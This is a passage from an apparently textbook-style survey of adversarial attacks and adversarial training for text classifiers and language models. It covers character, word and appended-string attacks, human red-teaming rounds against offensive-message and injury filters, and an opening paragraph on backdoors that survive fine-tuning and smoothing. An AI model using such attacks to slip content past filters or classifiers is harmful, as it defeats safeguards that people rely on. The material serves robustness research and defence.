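Other remedies are less dependable. The buyer could train the classifier a little further, but the signature backdoor can survive this. The trainer could prove that it ran the agreed algorithm, but the buyer would also need proof that the random numbers it used were really random. Smoothing can neutralise a backdoor if the buyer knows how large the secret changes are. But a trainer who knows how much noise the buyer will add can design the backdoor to use larger changes, and the noise needed to counter those may make the classifier useless on ordinary inputs.

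## Attacks on text classifiers and training against them

Text is discrete, so an attacker can't make a faint change to every word the way they can to every pixel of an image. A PGD step on the vector that represents a word in a network would usually produce a vector that matches no word. The attacker has to choose among a finite but enormous number of edited texts, and can at best use a gradient to guess which ones to try.

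The size of a text edit is also a poor guide to its effect on meaning. Changing each pixel of an image by at most 8/255 usually leaves its content the same, but changing one letter turns "the film is now worth seeing" into "the film is not worth seeing". A classifier should change its answer after that edit, so the new sentence is not an adversarial example. An attack on text therefore needs a rule for which edits leave the right answer unchanged. This rule replaces epsilon, and much of the disagreement about how robust text classifiers are is about how strict the rule should be.

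### Adding a distracting sentence

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) attacked systems that answer a question about a Wikipedia paragraph by copying a phrase from it. They left the original text unchanged and added a sentence at the end that resembled the question but did not answer it. For a question asking which ABC division handles domestic television distribution, the attack changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", took a fake answer from a fixed list, and produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Online workers corrected the grammar of such sentences, and other workers removed any that contradicted the right answer. The attack then tried up to five versions and kept the one that led to the worst answer.

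Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the right one. The attack lowered the average score of sixteen published systems from 75.4% to 36.4%. People's score also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but the attack keeps the lowest score from several attempts, so ordinary mistakes also lower the result. With one added sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2%, while the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely scored between 39.0% and 46.9%. Another version of the attack searched for any ten words, grammatical or not, that would confuse a system, and reduced the average of those four systems to 6.7%.

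When one of the four systems failed on a question it had previously answered correctly, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. The systems treated a sentence about NBC as if it were about ABC, a weakness that Jia and Liang call overstability. Image classifiers have the opposite weakness of being too sensitive to changes that do not matter.

Training on such examples gave one system little protection once the attack changed. Jia and Liang generated a distracting sentence for every training example and retrained the system from scratch, which raised its score under the original attack from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they used different fake answers and put the sentence at the start of the paragraph, the retrained system scored 39.2%, compared with 34.3% for the same system without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject certain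 answers. FGSM training on images fails in a similar way, because the network adapts to one narrow attack.

### Following the gradient from letter to letter

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use gradients even though letters cannot change gradually. Their classifier receives each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position shows which character it is. Replacing the letter $a$ with $b$ lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If $x_i^{(a)}$ is the entry for letter $a$ at position $i$ of the text, the loss changes by approximately

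$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

HotFlip uses a single gradient calculation to estimate how much each possible character swap would change the classifier's loss. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols allows 13,800 swaps, and testing them directly would take a separate run of the classifier for each one. The estimate relies on the same linear approximation as FGSM, which is less reliable here because a swap is not a small step. HotFlip therefore keeps the ten most promising series of swaps and recalculates the gradient after each added swap.

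Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorts news stories from the AG's News collection into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report about a South African township made the classifier label it as science and technology, with 95% confidence. On average, the attack changed about 4% of the characters. It changed a character only when the result was a non-word, so that readers would recognise the original word rather than mistake it for another. People's median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7% on the altered stories.

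The same method can replace whole words, but it needs stricter rules. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each substitute to be close in meaning to the original word and the same part of speech, and they left common function words alone. Under these rules, changing one or two words made a film-review classifier mislabel only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

### Searching for synonyms

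Later word-level attacks had much higher reported success rates. The best known is TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed for an attacker who sees only the classifier's labels and probabilities. One of their examples is a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." In the steps below, the original and final sentences are real, but the probabilities and rejected words are invented for illustration.

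1. **Rank the words.** The attack deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of "negative" falls. Suppose this probability is 0.90 for the full review, and falls to 0.60 without "contrived", 0.70 without "totally" and 0.78 without "situations". These three words go to the top of the list. The attack skips function words such as "the" and "in".
2. **List substitutes for the top word.** The attack takes up to 50 words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of "contrived". These vectors come from a special collection, adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
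3. **Filter the list.** It removes words that are a different part of speech. It also uses a separate network to turn the original and edited sentences into vectors, and removes any substitute that makes the two vectors too different.
4. **Try what remains.** Suppose "engineered" lowers the probability most, to 0.74. The label is still "negative", so the attack keeps the word and goes on to "totally".
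5. **Repeat.** "Fully" lowers the probability to 0.58. For "situations", both "circumstances" and "conditions" bring it below 0.5, which changes the label. The attack chooses the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, and stops.

The result is "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality", which the classifier labelled positive. The attack relies on the ranking in the first step. On single-sentence film reviews, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, but changing the same share of words at random positions lowered it only to 68.3%.

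TextFooler offers the same substitutes for a word wherever it occurs. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead takes substitutes from BERT, which was trained to predict missing words from their context. The attack runs BERT once over the whole text and collects the most likely words at each position. It leaves the original word visible, because a model given only "I like the" and a gap might predict "dog" as easily as "cat". BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, because "good" and "bad" fit the same sentences. For reviews, the attack therefore removes antonyms with a dictionary.

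The table compares the two attacks on classifiers built from BERT. Yelp and IMDB are collections of business and film reviews.

| Dataset | Accuracy before attack | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.6% | TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| Yelp | 95.6% | BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
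| IMDB | 90.9% | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| AG's News | 94.2% | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| AG's News | 94.2% | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |

BERT-Attack lowered accuracy only slightly more, but it changed fewer words and used fewer queries. Both attacks are greedy, meaning they settle one word before moving to the next. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot et al., 2018) describes an earlier attack that takes far more queries. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of edited texts and develops the most successful ones.

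### Successes that changed the meaning

These success rates matter only if the edited texts keep their original meaning. Jin and colleagues checked this with human judges, who gave original and edited film reviews the same label 92% of the time and rated their similarity at 0.91 out of 1 on average. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) thought similarity was too easy a test, because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ. They instead asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

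The average rating was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, well below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues consider the minimum. In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". This counted as a successful attack because BERT's answer changed from positive to negative, though many readers would also judge the altered review negative.

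The edits also damaged the grammar. An automatic checker found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. People shown a mix of real and edited reviews classified 69.2% of them correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its rules. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its substitute to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between the original and altered sentences, and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. They chose the thresholds so that people would on average agree that the meaning was unchanged. Under these rules, the attack rarely succeeded against BERT. SNLI and MNLI, the last two datasets in the table, test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

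| Dataset | Success rate, original rules | Success rate, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The rules about meaning account for nearly all of the drop. On single-sentence reviews, removing the rule on word similarity raised the success rate from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the rule on sentence similarity instead raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%.

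The choice of search affected an attack's success rate much less than how strict the rules for substitutes were. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for the genetic attack, but that lead came from accepting worse substitutes. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same rules, the genetic search did slightly better. Its success rate was 95.0% against TextFooler's 91.1% under TextFooler's rules, and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict rules.

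Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT was fairly robust to the synonym attacks of the time. This does not show that it is robust to every change that preserves meaning, because a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.98 probably excludes many acceptable edits along with the bad ones, and neither search can rephrase a whole sentence. The right rules also depend on the attacker. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, but a spammer may not care.

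Measured robust accuracy for text can therefore be too high if the attack misses adversarial examples, as with images, or too low if the attack counts edits that change the right answer as successes. Bartoldson and colleagues judged about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images invalid after a strong attack on a robust network. The share seems to be much larger for TextFooler's original examples.

### Training on shifted word vectors

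Before most of these attacks existed, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, had adapted the image recipe to text by changing the word vectors and leaving the words alone. They join the vectors of all the words in a text into one long list $s$, then take one step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss most steeply:

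$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s\, \text{loss}(\theta, s, y).$$

Training minimises the average over the training texts of

$$\text{loss}(\theta, s, y) + \text{loss}(\theta, s + r, y).$$

A network could make perturbations of any fixed size epsilon harmless by learning word vectors with very large norms. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by normalizing the vectors so that each coordinate has mean zero and variance one across the words of the training texts.

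A variant of the method penalises the difference between the network's outputs on the original and shifted vectors, much as TRADES later did for images. The penalty doesn't require labels, so the network can also train on unlabelled text. On IMDB, this variant reduced the error rate on ordinary reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%, which was about as good as any method at the time and a larger improvement than random shifts gave.

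Miyato and colleagues did not intend the method as a defence. The shifted vectors do not correspond to words, which are what an attacker normally supplies. A rough calculation shows how little the shifts resemble a real substitution. Each word vector for IMDB has 256 coordinates, so two random words typically lie about $\sqrt{2 \times 256} \approx 23$ apart. Epsilon limits the total shift across a review, and a value of 5 worked well. Spread evenly over an average review of 239 words, that shift moves each word by about 0.3. Even if it all went into one word, it would cover less than a quarter of the distance to a random other word. Synonyms lie closer together than random words, but an attacker who replaces several words still makes a few large moves, while the network has trained on many tiny ones.

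Small shifts can still improve accuracy on unaltered text, because they reduce overfitting by keeping the network from relying on exact values of the word vectors. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied the method to the vectors of individual characters, errors on unaltered news stories fell from 8.27% to 8.03%, and HotFlip's success rate fell from 98.2% to 87.4%.

FreeLB, a later method by Zhu and colleagues, searches for a harmful shift in several steps, as PGD does. With $X$ for the word vectors of a text, it aims for

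$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_F \le \epsilon} \text{loss}(\theta, X+\delta, y)\right],$$

where $\|\delta\|_F$ is the straight-line size of the shift across all words and coordinates. According to Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, work of this kind aimed at better ordinary accuracy and paid no attention to actual attacks on words.

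### Swapping words during training

A more direct defence trains the classifier on real substitutions. The version that needs the least computation attacks a finished classifier once, adds the misleading texts to the training set and trains again. The results were poor. Jin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 11.5% to 18.7% on single-sentence film reviews. Alzantot and colleagues found that training on their own adversarial examples did not make their classifier more robust. Morris and colleagues found no significant change with either the 7,382 examples that TextFooler produced or the 825 that passed their stricter rules. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (Wang and Wang, 2020) reports that accuracy under PWWS, a greedy synonym attack, rose from 26.3% to 29.3% for one IMDB classifier and fell from 13.5% to 10.5% for another.

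Adversarial examples made in advance target parameters that change once the classifier retrains. Adversarial training on images avoids this by attacking the current parameters at every step, but TextFooler and the genetic attack are far too slow to run that often. HotFlip is fast enough if it makes all its swaps at once after a single gradient calculation. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a classifier this way and lowered the success rate of the full attack from 98.2% to 69.3%, while training on random swaps lowered it only to 95.6%. The error rate on unaltered stories also fell, from 8.27% to 7.65%. The full attack still succeeded often, partly because it searched more thoroughly than the version used in training.

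Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, applied the same idea to synonyms. Let $v(w)$ be the vector of a word $w$ and $S(w)$ its set of synonyms. For each word in the text, the method picks the synonym with the largest estimated increase in loss:

$$w^* = \arg\max_{u \in S(w)} \; \left(v(u) - v(w)\right) \cdot \nabla_{v(w)}\, \text{loss}.$$

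The attack replaces the word whose best synonym scores highest, recalculates the gradient and repeats until the label changes or it has replaced 25% of the words. Suppose the gradient for a word is (2, −1), and two synonyms would move its vector by (0.1, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.1). Their scores, which are the dot products of these movements with the gradient, are −0.1 and 0.3. The attack therefore prefers the second synonym, even though it moves the vector less. Against an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, the attack produced 200 adversarial news stories in 29 seconds. The next fastest synonym attack took 643 seconds, and the genetic attack took 13 hours.

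During training, Wang and colleagues attack each text afresh and minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{loss}(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{loss}(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|Z(x) - Z(x_{\text{adv}})\|,$$

where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked text and $Z$ the list of scores for the labels. The last term keeps the scores for the original and attacked texts close together. The table shows results for the LSTM on AG's News. Accuracy under attack is for 200 stories and an improved genetic attack.

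| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 26.5% |
| Adversarial, without the last term | 92.6% | 83.0% |
| Adversarial, with the last term | 92.0% | 88.0% |
| TRADES | 91.9% | 24.0% |

Fresh attacks made a large difference and barely reduced clean accuracy. TRADES, which works well for images, did not help at all. Wang and colleagues conclude that text needs its own training methods, but it is unclear why TRADES failed, since their successful method, like TRADES, compares the outputs on clean and attacked texts. One difference is that TRADES calculates the ordinary loss only on clean text.

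According to Meng and colleagues, this method works only for networks that give a word the same vector in every sentence, which excludes BERT. They developed a fast attack for BERT that finds the word with the largest gradient and gets possible substitutes from a language model. It then chooses the substitute that moves the vector of the whole text furthest in a harmful direction. The attack can process many texts in parallel, so they could run it during training. They also used it before training on labels, to teach BERT to give a text and its attacked version similar vectors. Combining this earlier step with adversarial training made BERT more robust than adversarial training alone.

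Wang and Wang replaced words with random synonyms instead of ones chosen to cause errors, both in training and when the classifier was in use. Accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS attack rose from 26.3% to 82.2%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by less than two points. Some of this gain may be illusory, because random changes to the input make the classifier's probabilities vary between queries, which can mislead an attack that compares them. Athalye and colleagues had overcome random defences for images by averaging over many draws, which PWWS does not do.

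### Training on blends of synonyms

Dong and colleagues combined the two approaches. They search among word vectors, where gradients are useful, but only in the region between a word's actual synonyms. If $S(x_i)_1, \dots, S(x_i)_T$ are the allowed options for the $i$-th word, including the word itself, the attacker may replace its vector with any weighted average of theirs:

$$\hat{v}(x_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij}\, v(S(x_i)_j), \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij} = 1.$$

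The set of all such averages is called the convex hull, which is the smallest region that contains all the options and has no gaps or dents. For the two words in the earlier example, with vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1), the hull is the straight line between them, whereas interval bounds use the full square.

To search the hull without having to project back into it, Dong and colleagues write each weight as

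$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\hat{w}_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(\hat{w}_{ik})}.$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1 for any values of the numbers $\hat{w}_{ij}$, which the attacker adjusts by gradient steps.

Most points in the hull are still not words. In the example, weights of one half each give (0.5, 0.5), a blend that no attacker could type. Dong and colleagues therefore penalise the entropy of the weights,

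$$H(w_i) = -\sum_j w_{ij}\log w_{ij},$$

which is zero when one option has all the weight. It is 0.69 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.06 for 0.99 and 0.01, so the penalty pushes the attack towards real words. The full training objective for a text of $L$ words is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\hat{w}} \; \text{loss}(\theta, v(x), y) + \beta\, \text{KL}\left(p(v(x))\,\|\,p(\hat{v}(x))\right) - \frac{\alpha}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} H(w_i)\right],$$

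where $p$ stands for the classifier's probabilities. In one comparison, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 10 increased accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%, and clean accuracy rose slightly as well.

Dong and colleagues compared several perturbation sets on IMDB with an LSTM:

| Training | Under the genetic attack | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Small shifts in any direction (Miyato and colleagues) | 20.1% | 11.7% |
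| Gradient-guided word swaps (Ebrahimi and colleagues) | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| Box around the synonyms, with interval bounds | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| Convex hull of the synonyms | 79.0% | 77.1% |

Both methods that used the synonyms to decide where to search performed far better than searching small shifts in any direction did. The interval method also provides a certificate.

The training also changes the word vectors. Because the attacked vector is an average of the synonyms' vectors, each training step adjusts all of them together. Dong and colleagues initialised a new LSTM with the resulting vectors and trained it normally. It reached 73.4% robust accuracy without any other defence, compared with 7.9% for an undefended network.

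### The defences under the same attacks

These results came from different classifiers and attacks, and some defenders had trained on the attacker's synonym list. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested ten existing defences and a new one on BERT under the same conditions. An attack could change at most 30% of the words in a news story or 10% in a film review, try up to 50 substitutes for each word, and make a limited number of queries. The defenders had to make their own synonym lists from a different set of word vectors.

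The table shows some results for TextFooler (TF) and BERT-Attack (BA). SAFER and RanMASK are randomised defences, which randomly change or hide words in many copies of a text and combine the classifier's answers.

| Defence | AG's News, clean | TF | BA | IMDB, clean | TF | BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Examples made in advance | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
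| PGD on word vectors | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| Convex hull | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++, the new method, is FreeLB without the limit on the size of the shift. Each step has a fixed length, so the number of steps determines how far the vectors can move. FreeLB++ had the highest accuracy in every column except BERT-Attack on AG's News. It also raised clean accuracy, whereas adversarial training on images usually lowers it.

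Training on shifted word vectors thus gave more robustness than its original purpose suggested, once the shifts were large enough. FreeLB typically used an epsilon of 0.01. When Li and colleagues raised it to 1 on AG's News, accuracy rose from 30.5% to 45.8% under TextFooler but fell slightly under BERT-Attack, from 43.6% to 42.5%. The same change raised plain PGD's accuracy from 21.8% to 45.2% under TextFooler and from 31.5% to 45.3% under BERT-Attack. FreeLB++'s lead in the table therefore comes partly from tuning, because the other methods ran with the settings from their original papers.

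The convex hull did much worse here than in the tests by Dong and colleagues, partly because of the synonym lists. Its accuracy under TextFooler on AG's News was 39.0% when the defender used the attacker's list and 28.2% when the defender used a separate one. SAFER dropped from 46.6% to 31.8% in the same comparison. Li and colleagues argue that defenders cannot expect to know the attacker's list, and that future tests should assume they don't. Image defenders have a similar problem when they train with one norm and face attacks that use another.

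The accuracy of a randomised defence also depends heavily on how it combines its answers. SAFER's 31.8% on AG's News comes from averaging the scores for the altered copies of a text. When Li and colleagues let the copies vote, as the original method does, accuracy rose to 78.6%. They do not regard this gain as real robustness. A vote is often nearly unanimous, so replacing one word may leave the result unchanged, and a greedy attack then can't find the small drops in confidence it uses to choose replacements. This is the black-box counterpart of gradient masking, and an attack designed for votes might do much better.

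The robustness figures from these tests are less certain than the ranking. None of the attacks was tailored to the defence being tested, and an adaptive attack could lower the figures. On the other hand, Li and colleagues required a sentence similarity of only 0.84, far below the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues found necessary, so some of the counted errors probably come from texts whose meaning the attack had changed. The ranking applies to BERT, whose standard version has 110 million parameters, and may not hold for the much larger language models that now classify text.

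## Training against misleading text written by people and by language models

A spammer can write a completely new message instead of changing a few words in one that the filter already blocks. Against such an attacker, the perturbation set for a label contains every text for which that label is right. If $T_y$ is the set of texts whose right label is $y$, the defender would like to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_y \; \max_{x \in T_y} \text{loss}(\theta, x, y).$$

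Deciding whether a text belongs to $T_y$ takes a competent reader, so no algorithm can search the set the way PGD searches the small range around an image. Researchers therefore first paid people to search it, and later used language models to write some of the texts.

### Collect, retrain, repeat

Most of these projects follow the same loop:

1. Train a classifier on ordinary labelled text.
2. Ask people to write texts that it labels wrongly, and show them its answer after each attempt.
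3. Ask other people to check the right label, and discard texts on which they disagree.
4. Add the rest to the training data, retrain the classifier and return to step 2.

Each pass through the loop is called a round. A round with human writers takes a day or more, so the writers work against only a few versions of the classifier, whereas attacks in image training target a new version at every training step.

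Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, ran three rounds of attacks on a BERT classifier that detects offensive messages, retraining it between rounds. In each round they collected 1,000 offensive messages that the classifier marked as safe. Writers earned a point for each message that got past it, up to five points, with two attempts at each. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. From the second round on, messages had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one. But fewer than 1% of all submitted messages got past the latest classifier and were caught only by the original, so retraining explains nearly all of the added difficulty.

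For comparison, Dinan and colleagues collected 3,000 offensive messages from writers who were not trying to fool a classifier. The table shows F1 for the offensive class. F1 combines the share of flagged messages that are offensive with the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags.

| Messages added to the training data | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Messages written to mislead |
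|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Written to mislead | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The original classifier's score of zero is by design, since every misleading message had to get past it. Training on misleading messages helped most against other misleading messages, but it also caused more false alarms. On Wikipedia comments, the share of flagged comments that were harmless rose from 15% to 29%.

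The writers mostly avoided swearing, which appeared in fewer than 3% of the misleading messages, compared with 18% of the ordinary offensive ones. Three rounds of training had made the classifier harder to mislead with single messages. But when Dinan and colleagues let the writers reply within a conversation, where a harmless sentence can become an insult, the writers' average score rose again, to 2.89.

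*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used the loop on a larger scale. Its classifier reads a passage and a statement, and decides whether the statement follows from the passage, contradicts it or does neither. Three rounds produced 162,865 training examples. The table shows how BERT's accuracy on each round's test examples changed with more training data. Guessing would give an accuracy of 33%.

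| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SNLI and MNLI) | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Plus all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

Data from one round helped much less with the next round's examples. After training on rounds 1 and 2, BERT was still no better than guessing on round 3. Its accuracy on SNLI fell only slightly, from 91.3% before the three rounds to 90.9% after them.

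More data alone does not explain the gains. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of the ordinary data with the same number of examples from their rounds, the accuracy of RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT, rose from 45% to 73% on round 1 and from 27% to 42% on round 3.

The share of statements that produced a confirmed mistake fell from 18.3% in round 1 to 8.1% in round 2 and 8.6% in round 3. This drop is weaker evidence for the method because, after the first round, Nie and colleagues also replaced BERT with RoBERTa and began choosing at random among several trained copies, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of any single copy.

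### What happens after twenty rounds

Three rounds may be too few to show the full benefit. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran twenty rounds, which was feasible because they used only ten passages. They collected 11,000 statements with each of three methods. Some writers tried to mislead a RoBERTa classifier that was retrained after every round, some tried to mislead one that never changed, and some wrote without a classifier. Experts then wrote about 1,000 test statements on the same passages without trying to mislead a classifier.

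Training on ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds. By the end, the classifier trained on data from the retrained-classifier group was 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the latter. People scored 93.2%. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but accuracy with ordinary data had levelled off, so spending the same money on more ordinary data would probably not have produced an equally accurate classifier.

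The adversarial statements were longer and more varied, and their wording revealed less about the correct label. A classifier given the statement without the passage chose the right label 75% of the time for ordinary data and 70% for adversarial data. The adversarial data also helped a different network, ALBERT, which reached 85.8% with the adversarial data and 83.1% with the ordinary data.

The improvement did not carry over to other passages. On two outside test sets, all three methods left the classifier about as accurate as it was before the twenty rounds. Wallace and colleagues chose a small problem to imitate what a much larger effort might achieve on a general one. Their results give reason to expect similar gains from the larger effort only if its writers can cover the general problem as thoroughly as the writers in this study covered ten passages.

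### A filter for injuries in fiction

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a classifier that would almost never fail. They chose a harmless task to stand in for one where a single mistake could be a disaster. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters then estimated how likely it was that the new sentence introduced an injury to a character, and rejected the sentence if the score was above a threshold. They counted accepting a sentence that introduced an injury as a catastrophic failure.

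The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled story excerpts, about 10% of which contained a new injury. Ziegler and colleagues then attacked it in three ways and retrained it after each:

- Contractors wrote excerpts by hand that they thought contained an injury but that scored below 0.05. This gave 1,492 training examples. Other contractors judged only 46% of them injurious, which shows how uncertain the boundary was even for people.
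- GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' successful attacks, which added 12,514 examples.
- Contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples.

The tool combined gradients, as in HotFlip, with suggestions from a language model, as in BERT-Attack, but a person decided whether the result still described an injury. Each batch of adversarial examples replaced ordinary ones, so all the classifiers in the final comparison trained on the same number of excerpts.

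The thresholds were much stricter in use than during the attacks. Ziegler and colleagues looked for the lowest threshold that left the quality of the stories almost unchanged, and settled on values between 0.0017 and 0.0021. At these values, the classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. Readers who compared filtered with unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered ones 49% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. Blocking a quarter of legitimate email would make a spam filter useless, but such a strict threshold is practical here because the language model can write another sentence.

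To measure robustness, they timed how long contractors needed to find a failure. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Help for the contractor | Original classifier | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| Highlighting and suggestions | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Adversarial training doubled the time an attacker needed to find a failure, to 26 minutes. At that rate, one person could still find about 18 in an eight-hour day. The remaining failures tended to be milder, and often implied an injury without describing it. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found failures that described injuries directly, so the contractors' results understate what a skilled attacker could do.

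Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary excerpts. Of 100,033 new excerpts, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of these. Two misses are compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so even a test of this size could not have detected a large improvement.

Later that year, Ziegler, who posts online as dmz, wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]* (dmz, 2022) that the team had hoped to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and that they had fallen well short. He did not count this as proof that adversarial training cannot reach such reliability, since better training choices might have given a better result.

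### Larger models and the balance of computation

Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to make fewer mistakes but still have the same basic problem. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied the effect of size by turning language models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and judging film reviews. Their attacks add a short, often meaningless string of tokens to a text. A reader can ignore the string, so the right label stays the same.

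Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently more robust. During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples than smaller ones to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total, because they need more computation to process each one. Attacks succeeded more often as the attacker used more computation, even against adversarially trained models.

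Howe and colleagues then compared how much computation the attacker and defender need. If the defender doubles the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker can restore its success rate with less than double its own computation. The attacker therefore had the advantage at every model size they tested. Extrapolating the trend across sizes suggests that the defender might eventually gain the advantage with larger models.

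Adversarial training that took less computation would help the defender. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from latent adversarial training, which avoids a slow search over words by running PGD on the vectors inside a language model. Eight PGD steps still take about two thirds of the computation. To reduce the total, He, Lin and colleagues left the model's parameters unchanged and trained only a small correction to its internal vectors. They also ran the attack on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in certain layers removed, then applied the result to the full model, which amounts to a transfer attack on their own classifier.

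The table shows how often a gradient-guided attack on film reviews succeeded, and the computation per training step in trillions of operations.

| Training | Llama 8B, success | Llama 8B, cost | Qwen 3B, success | Qwen 3B, cost | Pythia 1.4B, success | Pythia 1.4B, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | – | 99% | – | 97% | – |
| On attacked texts | 58% | 3,750 | 35% | 331 | 19% | 162 |
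| On shifted internal vectors | 2% | 167 | 10% | 66 | 14% | 29 |
| Cheaper version | 15% | 140 | 26% | 39 | 33% | 20 |

This version used 29.6% less computation on average than ordinary latent training, but attacks succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. Removing too much of the copy also makes the training less effective. With Pythia, removing half of the neurons instead of a quarter raised the attack's success rate from 33% to 89%, because the attacks made on the smaller copy during training no longer worked well on the full model.

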